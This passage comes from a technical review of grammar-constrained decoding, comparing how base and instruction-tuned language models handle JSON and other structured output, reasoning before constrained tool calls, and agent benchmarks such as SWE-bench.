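| DeepSeek | 75.9 → 53.3 | 68.2 → 56.9 | 29.9 → 27.3 | 47.4 → 31.2 |
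| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 → 58.1 | 67.6 → 57.2 | 16.1 → 30.7 | 39.2 → 30.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 → 71.5 | 81.1 → 73.7 | 27.5 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 44.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 → 38.0 | 59.4 → 50.6 | 33.9 → 27.1 | 42.7 → 28.9 |
| Phi-3 | Not tested | 72.8 → 63.2 | Not tested | 60.4 → 40.9 |

Every tuned model lost points on both tasks, consistent with the headline claim. Only two of the five base models gained on each task, although Schall and de Melo write that most base models improved on IFEval. On SQuAD, the base models lost an average of 10 points, compared with 8 for their tuned versions.

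The biography results show the opposite pattern. On the advanced version of FActScore, the constraint lowered factual accuracy for all five base models and raised it for five of the six instruction-tuned models.

### What the scores reward

The SQuAD metric counts a response as correct if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, so a model can score by copying a long stretch of the passage without identifying the answer. Schall and de Melo limited responses to 64 tokens to discourage this, but that is still enough for a sentence or two.

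Without the constraint, the base versions of DeepSeek, DeepSeek-Coder and OLMo outscored their tuned versions. These are the same three base models that lost points under the constraint. Tuning is unlikely to have made all three worse at reading. More plausibly, the metric rewarded the base models' rambling answers, and the JSON format shortened them. If so, part of OLMo's 34-point loss comes from the metric.

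On IFEval, all five base models scored between 26% and 31% under the constraint, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 30.7% both before and after tuning. Any short JSON answer might score about this much, since a few words can easily satisfy an instruction to avoid commas or stay under a word limit. If so, Llama's rise from 3.2% to 28.7% shows little about its ability to follow instructions. The format may also conflict with instructions about layout, which would lower the tuned models' scores.

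Much of the headline result comes from Llama's base model, whose scores look unreliable. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 24% with or without the constraint. Meta reports 66.6% for the same model with the same number of worked examples, so the prompt or the scoring probably failed. Of the other four base models, only Mistral gained on SQuAD and only DeepSeek-Coder gained on IFEval.

Llama's apparent best result, on biographical details, may be unreliable. It got none of them right in free text and 35.3% in JSON, about the same as the tuned version. But its free-text responses averaged 832 facts each. With the study's default limit of 2,048 tokens, that is a fact every two or three tokens, which suggests heavy repetition or a counting error. Llama wrote so much without being credited with a single correct birth year, birthplace or occupation that its responses may have been scored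 wrongly.

The classification results are less stable than the main finding suggests. To simulate a constraint, Schall and de Melo prefilled `{"answer": "` and compared the likelihoods of the possible answers. This changed most MMLU scores by only a few points, but it lowered tuned Llama's score from 54.4% to 41.0% and Phi-3's from 67.4% to 55.4%.

Schall and de Melo saw no clear benefit from pretraining on code, which might be expected to help with structured output because code contains a lot of JSON. Under the constraint, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder beat plain DeepSeek by 5 points on SQuAD and 3 on IFEval, but gaps this small between two separately trained models don't establish a benefit.

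### Base models need a matching prompt

Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each combination of model, task and decoding method, where a training set allowed it. Their SQuAD comparison therefore mixes the effects of the mask and the prompt. This may explain why tuned models lost points in it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues, who kept the prompt the same, found that constrained decoding matched or improved on unconstrained results.

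A follow-up experiment on SQuAD changed only the prompt. The models still had to produce JSON, but the prompt was the one for plain-text answers. In a separate experiment, the prompt matched the grammar, but the JSON object had an extra "thinking" field before the answer. Each cell starts with the ordinary constrained score:

| Model | Base, plain-text prompt | Tuned, plain-text prompt | Base, thinking field | Tuned, thinking field |
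|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.6 → 37.7 | 72.7 → 71.5 | 59.6 → 21.0 | 72.7 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek | 53.3 → 4.8 | 56.9 → 53.5 | 53.3 → 36.4 | 56.9 → 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58.1 → 12.1 | 57.2 → 57.3 | 58.1 → 43.1 | 57.2 → 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.5 → 4.6 | 73.7 → 70.9 | 71.5 → 40.4 | 73.7 → 37.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 38.0 → 14.8 | 50.6 → 17.4 | 38.0 → 21.0 | 50.6 → 13.2 |

With the plain-text prompt, the base models lost 41 points on average. Four of the five tuned versions lost less than 4 points each, and the fifth, Phi-3, gained 7. This is by far the largest difference between base and tuned models in the study.

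The difference probably comes from low feasible mass, meaning that the model puts little probability on the allowed tokens. After nine questions with plain-text answers, a base model is likely to produce another plain-text answer. The grammar forces an opening brace instead, so the model has to continue from text unlike anything earlier in the prompt. A tuned model has usually been trained on enough requests for JSON to recover. The schema also accepted a null value for unanswerable questions, so a model that didn't recover could produce valid output without attempting an answer. Schall and de Melo don't report how often this happened.

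Scores rose more steeply under the constraint than without it as the number of worked examples increased to nine. But Schall and de Melo averaged these results over all their models, and the averages don't show whether base models need more examples than tuned ones.

The thinking field lowered every score, including Phi-3's, which fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that a reasoning field helps, but SQuAD mostly involves finding a phrase in a passage, so there is little to reason about. If the 64-token limit also applied here, some models may have run out of tokens before they reached the answer. Schall and de Melo instead suggest that models of this size struggle to explain an answer and keep to the format at the same time.

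They attribute the general losses to lower confidence. For questions that a model answered correctly only without the constraint, they compared the probability of the first answer token with and without the constraint. It was lower with the constraint, and they concluded that the grammar had blocked the model's preferred wording. But the grammar allows almost any token after the answer's opening quotation mark, so it could have blocked very little there. The unfamiliar text before the answer is a more likely cause. The comparison also includes only questions that the model got wrong under the constraint, and models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

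### Other tests of base models

An earlier study gives better evidence that base models gain more from a grammar. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), compared LLaMA, a base model, with Vicuna, a chat model made from it. The models had to extract facts from a text as triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The grammar accepted only names from Wikidata, a public database, which gave 2.7 million possible entities and 888 relations. The prompt contained four examples. The scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct (precision) with the share of correct facts that the model extracted (recall):

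| Model | Without a grammar | With a grammar |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (base) | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| Vicuna 7B (tuned) | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA 13B (base) | 12.9 | 30.6 |
| Vicuna 13B (tuned) | 14.4 | 26.1 |

The instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher than the base models without the grammar but lower with it, although the grammar improved their scores too. The difference is mostly in recall, which the grammar raised from 14.3% to 20.2% for the smaller LLaMA but lowered from 16.7% to 15.8% for the smaller Vicuna. The grammar also ruled out every name that isn't in the database, so the gains reflect more than the effect of correct formatting.

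Base models may also be more likely to return an empty output when a grammar allows one. The extraction grammar allowed an empty list, for texts with no facts to extract. Because beam search favors short outputs, the empty list was LLaMA 13B's top output every time. Vicuna 13B gave a non-empty list 46% of the time, while Vicuna 7B never did. The researchers suggest that the triplet notation is unnatural to a model trained on ordinary text, which makes a non-empty list even less likely. A stronger correction for length solved the problem. A grammar that lets a model decline to call a tool could have the same problem under beam search.

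A grammar can correct the wording when a model without training in the format gets the meaning right. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) tested GPT-3 on translating requests into a restricted form of English that a program could interpret. Given a request for important meetings that are three hours long, GPT-3 without constraints wrote "meeting whose label is important", which has the right meaning but isn't the required wording. With constraints, it wrote the required "meeting that is important".

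Training a model on the output format reduces the benefit of constrained decoding. *BenchCLAMP* (2022), a benchmark for translating text into formal notation, calls a grammar essential for GPT-3 and the related code model Codex when they have only a few examples. For fine-tuned models, the grammar produced an average gain of 2.7% with little training data and less than 1% with a lot. It sometimes lowered scores, because its rules came from the training data and didn't cover everything in the test.

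*STAGE* (2026) found something similar when it trained Qwen3-4B, which had apparently already been through general post-training, to turn text into JSON. Before this training, a grammar improved the structure of the model's output but not the values. The training improved both and raised the share of exact matches by 36 points. Adding the grammar to the trained model left exact matches unchanged and lowered the accuracy of the values by two points.

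Schall and de Melo recommend building structural constraints into training. *GrammarRL*, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, does this without example answers. A frozen reference model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output.

Tuned models also differ greatly from one another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared requesting JSON answers to 200 GSM8K problems with both requesting and enforcing the format. Enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 80.5% to 55.2%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 95.1% to 93.9%. Judging by their scores, both appear to be tuned versions. Knowing that a model is tuned is not enough to predict how it will respond to a grammar.

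Tuning may make models more sensitive to a request for an unusual style, even without a grammar. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added instructions such as "do not use any commas" to ordinary questions. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and used a language model to judge whether the restricted or unrestricted answer was more comprehensive. It chose the unrestricted answer in 77% to 98% of comparisons for the tuned models and 45% to 59% for the base models, which is close to chance.

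The tuned models could write full answers without commas. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the comma ban, they kept 59% to 96% of its length. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model's competence depend on a narrow style of writing. Another possible explanation is that base models follow such instructions less often, so the instructions affect their answers less.

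Nearly all the base models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. The main exceptions in the work covered so far are the diffusion models in Dang and Ermon's puzzles, and those models also gained a lot from a grammar. Newer base models may respond more like tuned ones, because developers now often mix agent data into pretraining.

### Do constrained base scores predict tuned ones?

Schall and de Melo also propose that a base model's score under constraints is an "early indicator" of how well it will produce structured output after tuning. They give no correlation to support this, but their published scores allow a rough check. The table gives the rank correlation between each of two rankings of the five base models and the ranking of their tuned versions under the constraint. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

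| Task | Base models ranked with the constraint | Base models ranked without it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| SQuAD Advanced | 1.0 | Not tested |
| Biographical details | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| FActScore, standard | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| IFEval | 0.0 | −0.7 |

This claim is better supported than the headline claim about base models. The constrained ranking was a better predictor than the unconstrained one on every task where both were available, and on three tasks it gave exactly the right order. The unconstrained scores may predict poorly because rambling raises them, and tuning largely removes rambling. If so, a grammar would be useful for comparing base models even where it lowers their scores.

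Five models is a very small sample, however, and the same five appear in every row, so the rows aren't independent evidence. Even when the order is correct, the models can differ greatly in how much they improve. On SQuAD, the base versions of Llama and DeepSeek-Coder were 1.5 points apart under the constraint, while their tuned versions were 15.5 points apart.

A grammar that supplies too much of the answer can also make models hard to tell apart. Another task in the 2023 study of LLaMA was to identify which person, place or thing a phrase referred to. Without a grammar, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% and the 33-billion-parameter model scored 54.1%. With a grammar that allowed only a short list of candidates for each phrase, they scored 77.2% and 80.3%, which narrowed the gap from about 17 points to 3.

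## Does it help to reason freely first and constrain only the call?

Letting a model reason in free text and applying the grammar only to the call usually helps post-trained models on tasks that require reasoning. This approach is largely untested on untuned models. It requires the model to signal when its reasoning is over, and models learn to do this at the right moment during post-training.

### Why an answer-only grammar removes computation

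A language model does a roughly fixed amount of sequential work for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Anything the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so writing out intermediate results lets it continue a calculation over more steps.

Suppose a user wants to know the price in euros of three $24 tickets plus a $15 fee, and the harness offers a currency conversion tool. If the grammar accepts only the call, the model must produce a number right after `{"amount":`, so it has to arrive at 87 without first writing that 3 × 24 is 72.

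Models need written steps even for very simple operations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result from the same series, in which models that could easily recall stored facts struggled to compare or classify them without first writing them down.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *CRANE*. If a grammar accepts only a finite number of outputs, it caps the number of tokens the model can write, however long the question is, and so also caps the number of steps that can each build on the one before. Their example is deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another. A grammar that accepts only "0" or "1" leaves the model a single token, and no model of this kind can then solve the problem for networks of every size.

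The proof assumes that:

- the model has a fixed number of layers;
- the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length;
- decoding is deterministic;
- two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are different, as most theorists believe. Circuits of fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰, and the path problem is among the hardest in NL.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can avoid the limit by allowing reasoning before the answer. For any step-by-step procedure of reasonable length, some model can then carry it out by writing one token per step.

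Neither result predicts how a particular model will do on a particular question, because the first concerns inputs that grow without bound and the second concerns a specially constructed model. The limit comes from the short output, not the mask, so it applies equally to an unconstrained model that answers immediately. The proof does not cover a JSON object with a free-text reasoning field, because the object's length has no upper bound.

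### Switching at delimiters

CRANE, the decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues built on this result, turns the grammar on and off during a single response, much like the structural tags described earlier. The prompt includes instructions and worked examples for putting mathematical expressions between double angle brackets. The grammar applies only between the brackets, which can appear several times.

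They tested nine instruction-tuned or reasoning models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which variables replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. These are averages over the nine models:

| Condition | Correct | Valid formula | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no grammar | 27.0% | 86% | 38 |
| Answer only, grammar | 28.3% | 96% | 26 |
| Reasoning first, no grammar | 31.6% | 89% | 185 |
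| CRANE | 36.7% | 94% | 196 |

The paper's comparison of CRANE with ordinary constrained decoding changes both the prompt and the grammar, because the constrained models weren't asked to reason. The table separates the effects of these two changes. The grammar added about one point without reasoning and five with reasoning, where gains for individual models ranged from 2 to 10. Some of that gain came from more than correcting notation, because the constraint also ruled out any variable that the problem didn't mention.

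A second test is closer to tool use. Three models had to translate 203 reasoning problems into formal logic for a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. Here the ordinary grammar also let the models reason, in comments. CRANE still solved 6 to 14 more problems (3 to 7 percentage points), although its formulas compiled about as often as those written under the ordinary grammar.

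### Switching when the model tries to stop

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler switch called In-Writing. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would end its response. The sampler discards that token and turns on the grammar, so the model must fill in a JSON object before it can finish.

The tests of In-Writing covered 17 open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, though not every model did every task. The prompts for most of these tasks asked for a plain-text answer and didn't mention JSON. On GSM8K without worked examples, Qwen3 4B scored 62.7% when a fixed search pattern extracted its answers from free text and 88.8% with In-Writing. The reasoning was identical, so the whole gain came from recovering the answer more reliably.

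The choice of trigger matters. Qwen3.5 9B's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 61.9% when an opening brace could also turn on the grammar. Mathematical notation often contains braces, which probably cut the reasoning short. A coding agent would face the same problem, since braces are common in code.

In-Writing also scored higher than CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, with 59% against 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two papers graded answers differently, so the size of the real gap is unknown. CRANE used a solver to check whether two formulas were equivalent, while In-Writing graded by hand and ignored differences between kinds of division and rounding.

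Reasoning freely first doesn't guarantee that the call will match the reasoning. In one GSM8K response, the model concluded that the answer was $52,500 and then entered 52 in the JSON, probably because the grammar for whole numbers blocked the comma. In another, it concluded that the answer was 0 and then entered 30, and a harness would have accepted the JSON in both cases.

### Three designs for the same call

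In the ticket example, a developer could leave room for the arithmetic in three ways. Suppose the prompt takes 200 tokens, the written arithmetic 20 and the call 15. Suppose also that a reasoning field takes 5 more tokens for its name and punctuation, and a free passage takes 1 more to end it.

| Design | What the model writes | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field in the JSON | `{"reason":"3 × 24 = 72, plus 15 is 87","amount":87,"to":"EUR"}` | 40 | 200 |
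| Free passage, then a constrained call | `3 × 24 = 72, plus 15 is 87.` and then `{"amount":87,"to":"EUR"}` | 36 | 200 |
| Second pass | The same passage and call, in two separate responses | 36 | 420 |

The second pass costs more because a model has to read the question and the passage again before writing the call.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these designs on mathematics and on joining the last letters of names, in the later study where they argued that a suitable grammar can't reduce accuracy. The scores below are averages over nine models, with a grammar enforcing the JSON in each design. The token counts are averages over the six Qwen models on GSM8K.

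| Design | GSM8K | Four names | Eight names | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field in the JSON | 81.2% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 169 |
| Free passage, then constrained JSON | 85.0% | 72.1% | 38.6% | 236 |
| Second pass | 83.5% | 71.5% | 37.8% | 226 |

The reasoning field scored lowest on average, but on four names most of the gap comes from three models that scored below 10% with it. One of them, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote 73 tokens per answer with the reasoning field and 157 with a free passage, so it may have worked through less of the problem. Qwen3 8B did best with the reasoning field, scoring 79.6% compared with 76.4% with a free passage. The prompts also differed between designs because each had to describe its own format.

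Reasoning freely before switching to JSON in a single response scored about the same as using a second pass, but the table's token counts omit the second model's input. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a second pass nearly doubles total token use, whereas switching to JSON within a single response added fewer than 15 tokens.

When the goal is to test a model's ability, a more serious drawback of the second pass is that the formatter may solve part of the problem itself. The formatter in these experiments was Qwen3 32B, which is much larger than the models under test. If a small model had stopped at "3 × 24 + 15", the formatter could have worked out the 87. *Thinking Before Constraining* found that in the logs of Tam and colleagues' earlier study, the model that extracted the answers sometimes corrected them. Draft-conditioned decoding avoids this by having the same model write both the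 draft and the final output.

None of these experiments ran a tool, but their results are consistent with *The Format Tax*, in which a separate formatting step recovered most of the accuracy lost to structured output.

### What changes without post-training

The formal limit on answer-only grammars applies to any weights, so it restricts a base model's computation as much as a tuned model's. But according to *Physics of Language Models*, many developers save most of their explicit reasoning data for the middle of training or for post-training. A base model trained without such data may write text that does little to solve the problem, even when it can reason freely before the call.

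In-Writing also relies on the model stopping once it has answered, but base models often keep writing. After finishing the ticket sum, a base model may invent a second customer. If the grammar turns on only after that, the call may contain the second customer's total.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives some evidence that choosing when to use a reasoning step is a separate skill from carrying it out. The study used internal directions to trigger particular kinds of reasoning step in a base model, and a classifier taken from a reasoning model to decide when to use each. Together they recovered part of the performance gap between the two models, though how much depended strongly on how the reasoning model was trained. The study concerns when to use reasoning steps, not when to make tool calls, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

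No experiment covered so far combines an untuned model, free reasoning and a grammar that applies only to the call. Every model in *CRANE* was instruction-tuned or trained to reason. Neither study by Nguyen and colleagues describes any of its models as untuned. Qin and colleagues let base models write their thinking and an action in one response, but the harness parsed the action without enforcing its format. Schall and de Melo gave base models a thinking field, but it was inside the JSON.

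### Supplying the trigger from outside

An evaluator who can't rely on an untuned model to end its reasoning has several options.

CRANE's delimiters, which trigger constrained decoding, suit a base model better than an end-of-text token because worked examples can show exactly where they go. This assumes that the model copies the pattern and that its reasoning doesn't contain a delimiter by accident. The evaluator can check the first assumption by counting how often the delimiters appear.

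If every example in the prompt begins with "Question:", the harness can let the model reason freely until it generates that word, then remove the word and turn on the grammar. This assumes that the model finishes one problem before starting another, which the layout of the prompt encourages.

**The decoder can force the trigger after a set length.** The library behind In-Writing has a setting for this, and one of its example configurations limits the free text to 600 tokens. Researchers who study reasoning models call the technique budget forcing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a mask that blocks every token except the one that ends the thinking, at limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens. A base model hasn't learned what that token means, so ordinary words are a safer choice. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*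 (2025) adds "Final Answer:" when a response reaches its limit, or the marks that open a code block for programming tasks.

A forced trigger is useful only to the extent that the model has done the necessary reasoning by then and hasn't moved on to something else. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of model compression, shows how much the limit on thinking can matter. It tested Qwen3 1.7B, a post-trained model, on competition mathematics. The original model scored 74.2% when forced to answer after about 1,000 tokens of thinking and 90.2% when allowed up to 32,000 tokens to finish. One heavily compressed copy scored 41.4% when forced to answer at the lower limit but only 27.8% at the higher one, because it often failed to finish. The short limit therefore understated the original model's ability but showed that the copy could solve problems it otherwise left unfinished. An untuned model could resemble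 either, so an evaluator should try several limits.

*Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model prompted for a final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. A grammar that accepts only the call would prevent this, unless the call has a free-text field where the model can keep correcting itself.

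*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) ends the reasoning once the model's answer is stable and its certainty is high. This avoids choosing a length, but it assumes that a confident model is usually right, which an evaluator would have to check for each checkpoint. In the same study, forcing models to keep thinking until they were certain or reached a limit made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and sometimes made a 70-billion-parameter one worse, so a minimum length isn't a safe default either.

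## How are base models run through multi-step agent tasks?

An evaluator can run a base model through a whole agent task by presenting the task as a document for the model to continue. Two studies from 2026 do this with plain-text transcripts instead of a chat template, and neither uses a grammar to block illegal tokens. Both also start the base model partway through a run recorded from a post-trained model, so the base model's score partly reflects the post-trained model's work.

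Format errors matter more in a long task than in a single call because they accumulate. Qin and colleagues tested an early checkpoint that produced readable output in 89% of turns. If one unreadable turn ends the run, a model with that rate has a 3% chance of getting through 30 turns. At 99%, the chance is 74%. A model that formats most of its turns correctly can therefore still fail most of its tasks, although real harnesses often let a run continue after an unreadable turn.

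### Starting from the task alone

In the test described earlier, Yu and colleagues gave six base checkpoints only the task statements from SWE-bench Verified, with no earlier steps to imitate. Five fixed none of the issues, including both DeepSeek V4 models, whose post-trained versions scored highest of the six. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranked fourth. Yu and colleagues think it did better because it was more familiar with agent-style text, not because it was better at coding.

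The model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a smaller model in the same family, gives this explanation some support. Qwen describes the model as "pre-trained only" but says its training covered the chat template's control tokens, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. The model presumably learned those tokens from text formatted as chats. Other developers train on whole agent runs before post-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a training stage that used recorded runs of coding, research and tool use. This stage improved results on most agent benchmarks after post-training.

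The five zeros are harder to explain. Yu and colleagues don't say how they connected the checkpoints to the harness in this test, or how many turns the harness could read. In a related experiment, an overloaded server returned empty responses to some requests, and the software recorded those attempts as ordinary failures. One checkpoint scored zero under these conditions and 34.7% on a clean rerun, so the researchers capped simultaneous requests and deleted the empty results.

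### Turning a chat request into a document

A coding harness normally sends its model a list of messages and expects a structured tool call in return. A base model can't handle that exchange, so Yu and colleagues built a bridge, a program that sits between the two and translates. At each turn, the bridge does the following:

1. It converts the messages and tool descriptions into a plain-text transcript, with labels such as "User:" and "Tool Result:".
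2. It adds an instruction line, which says that the investigation is complete and asks for exactly one action that edits the existing source code.
3. It adds a turn header, "Assistant (tool call):".
4. It adds a prefill, the opening characters of an action. For a harness that reads JSON calls, these are `[{"`. For one that reads commands from a code block, they are the marks that open the block.
5. It samples a continuation from the base model, puts the prefill back in front, parses the result and returns it to the harness as an ordinary tool call.

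The instruction line makes sense only because the model takes over after the investigation is complete. The bridge was built for a test that replays another model's successful run, stops just before the step that fixed the bug, and gives the base model at most three steps to fix it. On a fresh task, the same line would instruct the model to edit code it hadn't read.

Yu and colleagues arrived at this design by trial and error. With only the turn header, 47.9% of one checkpoint's completions continued in prose, and more than half of those contained an invented tool result or user message. The instruction line didn't fully solve this. Of the completions that still failed to parse, 79% repeated the instruction as a new system message. The order also mattered, since only 12% of completions contained a parsable action when the instruction came after the turn header.

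The prefill made the biggest difference. Yu and colleagues compared 48 completions with it and 48 without it, drawn from eight partly finished tasks:

| Share of completions that | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a parsable action | 27% | 50% |
| Edit the repository | 10% | 27% |
| Repeat the instruction line | 19% | 8% |

The number of parsable actions rose from 13 to 24 and the number of edits from 5 to 13. These counts are small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

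### A constraint on the first tokens only

A prefill fixes the first few tokens of a call and leaves the rest unconstrained. The harness decides that the model will make a call and opens it, which a model with a learned format would do itself. The model must still name a real tool, write well-formed arguments and close the call. Half of the prefilled completions failed after the opening. A full grammar would have kept them valid, though some might still have run out of tokens before finishing the call.

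With a limit of 512 tokens per turn, 95% of completions hit the limit mid-command. Doubling the limit raised the share of completions that parsed from 68% to 80%. Since 68% had parsed at the lower limit, either the parser accepted some unfinished commands or the models had completed one action and started another. If the parser accepted unfinished commands, the harness may have run edits that the model never finished writing.

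The prefill also leaves the model no room to reason before it acts. Yu and colleagues therefore tried having the model write a short plan first. This lowered the share of parsable actions from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue instead of acting. Their final design has no plan step. Reasoning before a constrained call usually helps post-trained models, but a base model may continue the reasoning and never make the call.

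### Continuing a recorded run

Qin and colleagues' method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), uses a different layout, in which the model reasons before every action. In a single completion, the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text under a Markdown heading, then a command between XML tags. Sampling stops at the closing tag, so the model can't make up the command's output. The harness runs the command, adds the real output between a separate pair of tags and prompts the model for the next step.

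A run begins with three steps from another model's recorded attempt at the same task. Qin and colleagues took the steps from three post-trained models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, and gave every base model the same three steps for a given task. Each step is a complete round of reasoning, action and output, and the base model continues the pattern. This may be why reasoning before each action works here even though a plan step failed in the bridge.

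ASAP also gives the model one hint for each of two common failures. If the model submits its work too early, the harness rejects the submission with a reminder to edit at least one source file. If the model keeps issuing the same command, the harness skips the repeat and suggests a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the run. Qin and colleagues don't report scores without the hints, so the hints' effect on scores is unknown.

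Six base models attempted each task in three benchmarks eight times. On SWE-bench Verified, the models ran in two open-source harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and BrowseComp-Plus tests research with a search tool. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | OpenHands, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench, pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 |
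|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% |

Every model completed some tasks on every benchmark without any change to its weights, but the weaker models were inconsistent. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B fixed about 121 of the 500 issues at least once in eight attempts, but fixed none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5 fixed 82 issues in all eight attempts.

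The choice of harness affected the scores. When Qin and colleagues switched from SWE-agent to OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 3. The models' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.89.

Looking up the answers online probably contributed little to these scores. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs for attempts to use the network and found them in 0.6%. The model seemed to be looking for the known fix in only 17 runs.

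### What remains after the format works

Fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how much ability ASAP misses. Qin and colleagues trained four of the models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again on SWE-bench Verified. The two stronger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained only about 3 points each, while the two weaker ones gained about 12 each, reaching 19.6% and 18.7%. Either ASAP missed some of the weaker models' existing ability, or the examples taught them something new.

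Full post-training made a larger difference. In SWE-agent's original setup, the post-trained versions of MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 74.0% and 49.4% of the issues, respectively. Both base models usually tested their code, but after a failed test they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions.

The base models were also poor at ending a task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B explicitly submitted its work in only 20.6% of runs but fixed the issue in 34.2%, so the harness must have graded changes that the model never submitted. If only submitted work had counted, the model could have scored at most 20.6%.

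The two strongest models failed in different ways over 300 runs each. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed 201 times, and in 128 of those runs its patch was wrong or caused an error. MiMo-V2.5 failed 174 times, and in 101 of those runs it changed nothing, often after a long or repetitive search through the code. A grammar could at most have helped with some of the runs that produced no patch. It can't make a model choose the right fix or switch from reading to editing at the right time.

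### The cost of writing everything in JSON

Qin and colleagues compared four layouts on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three attempts per task:

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 13% | 14.67% | 30% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 35% | 30.67% | 47% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38% | 38.00% | 52% |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

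Both models scored more than 27 points lower with JSON than with the best format. An evaluator who tried only JSON would have concluded that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could hardly fix anything. The smaller differences between the other formats are less certain because there were only 100 tasks, although the formats ranked in the same order for both models.

Qin and colleagues think base models have difficulty keeping to a rigid format for an entire interaction. Part of the difficulty may come from writing code inside JSON strings, where every quotation mark needs a backslash and every line break has to appear as `\n`. A ten-line edit with quoted text becomes one long line of escaped characters, unlike most of the code in a model's training data. Inside XML tags, the same edit can be written as ordinary code.

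### Would a grammar rescue the JSON condition?

Neither study tested a full grammar. A grammar would have removed the unreadable turns, but Qin and colleagues don't report how many there were in each format. A grammar could recover much of the loss if most of the JSON runs failed because of missing brackets or bad escapes, but it would recover little if the models wrote worse code inside JSON strings.

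Results from post-trained models on single-turn tasks are mixed. Lee and colleagues, who developed PA-Tool, raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection score on the RoTBench benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1% by enforcing a JSON schema, and they attribute the gain to removing format errors. But in one test by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B scored 0% when it had to answer entirely in JSON, with or without constraints.

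The closest existing study of a whole agent loop, *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023), enforces the order of the turns but not the contents of each call. It describes an agent as a finite-state machine whose states are labels such as "[Thought]", "[Action]" and "[Observation]". The model writes a chunk of text, and a monitor checks the order of its labels. At the first illegal label, the monitor discards the text from that point on and adds as much of the next label as the rules determine. If only "[Action]" can follow, it adds the whole label. If either "[Thought]" or "[Final Thought]" can follow, it adds only the opening bracket, and the model completes the label.

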